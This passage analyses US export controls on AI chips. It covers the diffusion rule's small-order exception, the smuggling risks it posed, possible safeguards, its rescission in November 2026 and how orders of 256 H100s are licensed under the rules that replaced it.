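Anthropic supported the diffusion rule but asked the government in April 2025 to lower the amount that Tier 2 customers could buy without a license. It accepted that the threshold served legitimate commercial purposes but argued that it also created a smuggling risk. It did not propose a new number and wanted the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from four government departments, to choose one after weighing the smuggling risk against the needs of ordinary trade.

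Anthropic's evidence supports its general concern better than its specific recommendation. It cited Chinese companies' use of shell companies in third countries, which is directly relevant. But its largest example, an alleged $390 million server fraud in Singapore, would have been almost ten times the annual limit. Another involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million that went to China through a South Korean company. At about $230 each, few if any of these can have been data-center AI chips like the H100.

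Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule. It trains its own models on large numbers of chips, and it told the government that chips were scarce and that the rule would help keep new AI data centers in the United States. This interest may have made restrictions on foreign buyers seem less burdensome to Anthropic than to those buyers, though it does not make Anthropic's point about smuggling wrong.

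CSIS named small orders and licensed purchases within a country's cap among the few loopholes left after the diffusion rule and a related rule on chip factories. It expected both to involve "much smaller quantities" than earlier loopholes, and was more worried about whether BIS could track what each customer had bought.

That expectation is reasonable for any one customer, but LPP had no overall limit, so whether it is reasonable for all customers together depends on how many could pass an exporter's checks.

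Whether LPP was a loophole depends partly on what it is compared with. Under the previous rules, most companies in Malaysia could buy any number of H100s without a license. LPP would have limited each to 1,699 a year, making smuggling through Malaysia harder than before. But smuggling would still have been easier than if every order required a license, which is closer to what Anthropic had in mind.

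Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license, and Harithas observed that LPP gave them a way to get chips without one. If BIS had corrected the drafting problem in section 740.2, LPP would have loosened the controls in a region where the US government was already worried about Chinese access to chips.

Harithas was nevertheless skeptical of tight limits. He argued that Tier 2 countries would resent being kept behind the frontier and might gradually build AI systems that depended less on the United States, perhaps with the help of open Chinese models. He also warned that the threshold would become more restrictive over time. The total TPP would stay the same, so it would allow fewer chips of each new generation, and customers would fall further behind developers who bought more computing power every year.

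In April 2025, another CNAS publication similarly recommended that any revised rule "allow easy diffusion of chips at low quantities" (CNAS, 2025), though it also recommended action against smuggling and continued caps on countries that might overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Six weeks later, the think tank published Grunewald and Fist's estimate. Their six recommendations concerned better tracking and enforcement and did not include a lower threshold for small orders, although BIS had by then stopped enforcing the existing one.

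In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a January 2025 RAND paper, Heim (2025) presented the rule as an attempt to use computing power as leverage to preserve the lead of the United States and its partners, manage security risks and spread the benefits of AI. A small-order exception fits that approach because the smallest buyers have the least influence on who leads in AI. It fits less well when chips are diverted, because the harm then depends on who ends up with them.

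### Possible safeguards

#### A lower limit

Halving the limit to about 850 H100s would double the number of companies needed to collect 51,000 chips, from 30 to 60. A limit of 170 H100s would raise the number to 300. Each additional company would need its own bank account, address and story for the exporter, so a smuggler would have more chances to make a mistake.

Lowering the limit would also have affected legitimate buyers. A limit of 850 would still have covered both Amgen's system in Iceland and the Helios supercomputer in Poland, but 170 would have covered neither. A moderate cut might therefore have been worthwhile, but a severe one would have excluded some of the research institutions that the exception was supposed to help, without stopping a smuggler who wanted only a few dozen chips.

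#### Approval before shipment

BIS could have reviewed each order before it shipped, and the workload might have been manageable if the agency's estimate of 800 submissions for the whole rule was realistic. But every customer would have lost the main advantage of the exception, and an official who saw only the LPP statement would have had little to review.

A waiting period for larger orders would have been less disruptive. BIS already used one for License Exception NAC, which required 25 days' notice. With a similar period for LPP shipments above the advance-notice threshold, officials could have looked into an unfamiliar customer before the chips shipped. To prevent customers from avoiding the wait with smaller shipments, BIS would have had to apply the threshold to each customer's total for the year.

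BIS can intervene without first proving a crime. Epoch AI noted that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

#### Better information about owners

The easiest improvement would have been to lengthen the form. BIS could have required each customer to name its ultimate parent and the people who controlled it, and to state the number of chips, their TPP, the delivery address and the customer's total for the year. With those details in one database, BIS could have found customers that exceeded their limit or shared an owner or address, which would have addressed much of CSIS's concern about tracking.

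Asking about addresses and ownership would not have caught a smuggler who used different addresses and paid unrelated people to pose as owners. Ownership can also change after the sale. But false answers would have given investigators more to work with than no answers.

Grunewald and Fist proposed that exporters and owners notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership involving controlled chips. This would extend the record beyond the first delivery, where LPP reporting normally ended. They also recommended rewards for whistleblowers, which could be particularly useful against shell companies because the people who set one up know who is behind it, while an outsider may have only plausible documents.

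#### Inspections

LPP customers did not agree to inspections, and BIS had few people to carry them out. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Visiting each of the 30 buyers once would mean five visits per officer, on top of their work on every other controlled product. Grunewald and Fist supported a White House request to raise the bureau's annual budget from $191 million to $313 million.

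An inspection visit can also fail to detect diversion. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's auditors and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. To detect such replicas, an inspector would have to confirm that the machines worked and contained the right chips.

Counting chips can reveal a discrepancy for investigators to pursue. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference does not show that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI allowed that none may have. For LPP customers, BIS would have had trouble establishing how many chips to look for.

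#### Location verification

Grunewald and Fist also wanted chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. One method measures how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

Location verification has a clear advantage over inspections because BIS could require a monthly check on every chip without sending anyone to the site. A replica server could not reply to the check. If a chip stopped responding, BIS would know which customer had bought it. CNAS (2026) still recommended location verification in May 2026 as a safeguard against diversion.

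The paper suggested that BIS encourage the technology by making periodic checks a condition of export licenses. LPP orders didn't require a license, so BIS would have had to add the condition to the exception itself. It would also have had to decide what to do when a broken network connection kept a chip from replying, and how to stop owners from tampering with the software.

A location check would not reveal that 30 customers had the same hidden owner, or that one had sold its chips to a neighbor in the same city. It would not detect remote rental either, because the chips would be where the customer said they were. To restrict rental, BIS would have needed a condition on who could use the chips. It had already written one for AIA, whose buyers promised not to rent chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for the largest training runs. But no LPP customer had enough chips to complete a run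 of that size within a year, so the same promise would have had little effect. To prevent Chinese developers from renting LPP customers' chips for smaller runs, BIS would have had to set a much lower threshold or restrict who could rent chips for runs of any size. Either way, small cloud companies would have had to find out who their tenants were.

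## Which rules govern a small order now

An exporter can no longer use LPP. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, effective 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and it mentions no replacement for small orders in its summary of the new rule. Whether an exporter needs a license to sell 256 H100s now depends on the buyer's country, who owns the buyer and, if the buyer rents out computing power, who its customers are. The number of chips matters only for such rental businesses.

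### How the exception ended

BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would rescind it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO compares the two published versions of this announcement. BIS wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was finished. LPP therefore remained in the Code for another eighteen months.

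The government's regulatory agenda listed a plan to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Its regulatory plan for 2026 called for a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), but BIS missed that date by seven weeks.

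#### Orders placed before the rescission

A promise not to enforce a rule is harder to apply to what the rule permits than to what it prohibits. Suppose an exporter sold 256 H100s to a buyer in India in August 2025. The exporter would not have needed a license before the diffusion rule, and BIS had said it would not enforce the new requirement, so the exporter had no practical need for LPP.

For a buyer in Saudi Arabia, the license requirement dated from October 2023, and the non-enforcement policy did not remove it. LPP might have spared the exporter an application, but section 740.2 seemed to bar LPP for Saudi Arabia, and BIS was acting as if the rule that created LPP was no longer in effect. GAO concluded that the announcement had in practice suspended the rule's provisions on eligibility for license exceptions, along with its licensing and reporting requirements. BIS's May 2026 guidance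 on Chinese-owned buyers referred exporters to the short list of exceptions in section 740.2, which did not include LPP.

The sale to India carried a different and smaller risk. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not submitted the policy. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case. On that view, an exporter that shipped to India in August 2025 without a license or the LPP paperwork could in theory face a penalty until August 2030.

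BIS seems unlikely to pursue such a case. Pillsbury thought exporters could argue that they had relied on the announcement, and BIS now describes the November 2026 rule as formalizing what it announced in May 2025. A very cautious exporter could have followed the LPP steps anyway, since a signed statement and an email take little effort.

#### Whether section 740.29 has gone

BIS says it is rescinding "the regulations implementing" the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the removal of "most" of that rule, including "a number of license exceptions", and says BIS kept License Exception ACM. Gayed, who writes for investors, lists LPP and section 740.29 among the deletions.

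These accounts are consistent, and it seems almost certain that LPP has ended. Copies of the regulations saved before 19 November 2026 still contain section 740.29, so an exporter who finds the exception in an older copy should check the current text.

No public record shows whether anyone ever used LPP. Exporters could have used it even if, as BIS says, the diffusion rule "has never been enforced." Any use should have left a signed statement in BIS's inbox and, for shipments from the United States, the code C75 on an export declaration. Exporters had little reason to use LPP in the few months before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

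### An order for 256 H100s in December 2026

In the November rule, BIS went back to the country groups that needed a license under the October 2023 controls. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". (Readers who look up the rule will find AI chips under the name "SI semiconductors". A presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

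The order is the same as in the earlier Brazilian example: 256 H100s, or 4,050,944 TPP.

#### A university in India

India is in Country Group A:5, one of the two partner groups that BIS exempted in October 2023, and is not among the five added countries, so an Indian university can receive the chips without a license. It does not have to sign a statement for BIS or track an annual limit, and it can buy through a local reseller. The same terms would apply to an order of 25,600 chips.

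The exporter still has to check the end-use and end-user restrictions in Part 744. It also has to confirm that the buyer does not belong to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, which is easy for most university buyers but may not be for a private company.

The exporter should also check the list of countries again before shipping, because the Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries on it after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that the consequences could include new license requirements.

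#### A hospital in the United Arab Emirates

Until July 2026, an exporter needed a license to send even one H100 to the United Arab Emirates, because the country was in Group D:4. On 10 July, BIS moved it from D:4 to A:5, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

India's membership in A:5 is enough to avoid the country-based license requirement. For the Emirates, BIS created a separate framework that limits access to advanced AI chips to entities it has approved. The exporter therefore first needs to find out whether the hospital is approved and what the approval covers. If the hospital has no approval, the exporter should expect to need a license, even for one server.

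The five countries BIS added in November do not include the Emirates. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the July framework, so it is safer to assume the framework still applies. Under LPP, as BIS described it, the same hospital would have needed only to sign the statement.

#### A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia

The exporter needs a license for this order because the buyer's parent is in China. Since 19 November 2026, it would need one to ship these chips to Malaysia even if the buyer had no Chinese parent. LPP would not have helped, because BIS excluded buyers with a parent in China.

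The first ground was in doubt for about a year. BIS had introduced the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in November 2023 as a restriction on end users, in section 744.23 of the regulations. In the diffusion rule, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too.

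Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the resulting concern that Chinese AI companies had bought high-end Nvidia chips, including Blackwell models (the generation after the H100), through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licenses.

BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers predated the diffusion rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not apply to it. It allowed legitimate data-center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". In June, BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips. Those products include the encryption hardware that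 BIS had left off the list of products eligible for LPP.

BIS's reading makes sense as policy, since officials who wanted to relax controls on friendly countries probably did not mean to let Chinese companies buy freely abroad. But that reading was less obvious from what BIS had published, and GAO had called the non-enforcement policy "blanket" less than three weeks before the guidance came out.

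The license would also be hard to get, unless the case-by-case review that BIS introduced for certain chips in January 2026 covers H100s sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

#### Other buyers in the five countries

Like the Brazilian university in the earlier example, a Malaysian-owned hospital now needs a license for its 256 chips. If the university already has its servers, it also needs a license to give eight of them to a public hospital, because the new requirement covers transfers within the five countries.

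BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. For example, a US drug company's laboratory in Singapore can receive the chips without a license if the exporter reports the transaction. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026. Morrison Foerster says there is also a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

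The table compares these results with LPP as BIS described it. The comparison assumes that the buyer will use the chips itself and that Part 744 does not otherwise restrict the sale.

| Buyer of 256 H100s | License needed in December 2026? | Could the buyer have used LPP? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University in India | No | Yes |
| Hospital in the United Arab Emirates | Depends on whether BIS has approved the hospital | Yes |
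| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, on two grounds | No |
| Malaysian-owned hospital in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| US company's laboratory in Singapore | No, but the exporter must report | Yes |
| University in Brazil | Yes | Yes |

Locally owned hospitals and universities in the five countries now need a license for even a single chip, so the November rule is stricter for them than the diffusion rule would have been.

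By contrast, buyers in most other former Tier 2 countries, such as Poland and Switzerland, have no annual limit, and their countries have no cap. BIS's previous system restricted large orders almost everywhere. The current one applies in fewer places but restricts orders of every size there.

### Computing power for Chinese companies

The November rule has one quantity threshold. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applies wherever the data center is, including in countries like India where an ordinary order needs no license.

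Up to 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, fit within the threshold, which is about 45 percent of LPP's annual limit. The threshold is equivalent to only about 200 B300 chips in GB300 systems, so two full 72-chip racks would fit within it but three would not.

In 2009, BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has now restricted rentals to Chinese companies by controlling the supply of chips to the data center.

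#### How the threshold would affect a small order

If an Indian cloud company orders 256 H100s for a new data center and plans to rent all of them to one Chinese developer, the new control does not require a license, because the chips provide about a third of the threshold amount.

Now suppose the developer already rents 600 H100s in the same data center. With the new chips it would have 856, or 13,545,344 TPP. If the exporter knows this, it needs a license for the order, although the order is no larger than before.

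Sending the new chips to another building does not change the result if the two sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two unconnected sites apparently count separately. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each, but training one model on all 1,400 would be difficult without linking the sites, which would make them count together.

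BIS's new control also covers later changes of use, which the LPP paperwork would not have shown. The owner or operator of a data center needs a license if it starts to provide computing power above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even if it was not a party to the original sale. An operator that was already above the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue.

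BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. That goes further than the LPP statement. But the license requirement depends on what the parties know, and a developer that hides behind a shell company may be as hard to identify as a hidden buyer of chips.

Commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS said they do not pose the same threat to national security. An operator relying on this exemption would presumably need a way to tell what its customer was running, since the same chips can also train a language model.

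Computing power below the threshold can still be useful. A Chinese developer could rent 758 H100s from one data center without triggering the new control, as long as no other restriction applied. Repeating the training of DeepSeek-V3 on those chips would take about five months, compared with ten weeks on a full LPP allowance.

Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. For a small cloud company, those details may matter more than the size of any one order.

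### Thresholds that officials considered

Between the diffusion rule and the November rule, news reports described two other small-order thresholds, one much lower than LPP's and one higher.

Reuters reported in April 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the Trump administration was considering lowering the cutoff from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold in the same month. Two weeks after the Reuters report, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

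A limit of 500 H100s comes to 7,912,000 TPP, or 29 percent of LPP's annual limit. The university's 256-chip order and the 440-chip Helios system in Poland would each still have fit. A customer buying newer hardware could have received only two GB200 racks or one GB300 rack.

If BIS had applied the lower figure to each customer's annual purchases, the 30-buyer scheme in the earlier example would have needed 102 buyers to get the same number of chips.

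BIS had promised to replace the diffusion rule with "a much simpler rule", but the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that it was not clear after the May announcement what the new rule would look like. It was therefore also unclear whether small orders would keep their own exception.

In March 2026, news reports described a draft with lighter treatment for up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, that is 60,000,000 TPP, more than twice LPP's annual limit and equivalent to about 3,800 H100s. (Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these chips. If the draft counted modules, the total would be twice as high.)

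The comparison overstates how generous the draft was for training, because a B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 B300s match the peak speed of about 2,500 H100s, or roughly one and a half times a full LPP allowance.

The table converts each threshold to the same unit.

| Threshold | TPP | H100-equivalents | Share of LPP's annual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPP, January 2025 | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 100% |
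| Cutoff reported in April 2025 | 7,912,000 | 500 | 29% |
| Draft reported in March 2026, counting single chips | About 60,000,000 | About 3,800 | About 220% |
| Data-center control, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 | 45% |

The LPP figure limited what one customer could receive in a year, whereas the data-center control's figure limits how much computing power a Chinese company can use at one time. Under the March draft, a buyer who qualified for "lighter treatment" might still have needed a license.

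The draft was probably the rule that BIS withdrew from White House review that month. The withdrawn rule was titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", and its agenda entry covered both the partial rescission of the diffusion rule and a new framework for exports. Eight months later, BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule but did not announce a new threshold for small orders.

BIS could still add an exemption for small orders. The November rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. A supplier with customers in Brazil or Malaysia could comment and ask for one. The supplier may also have to persuade other agencies. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
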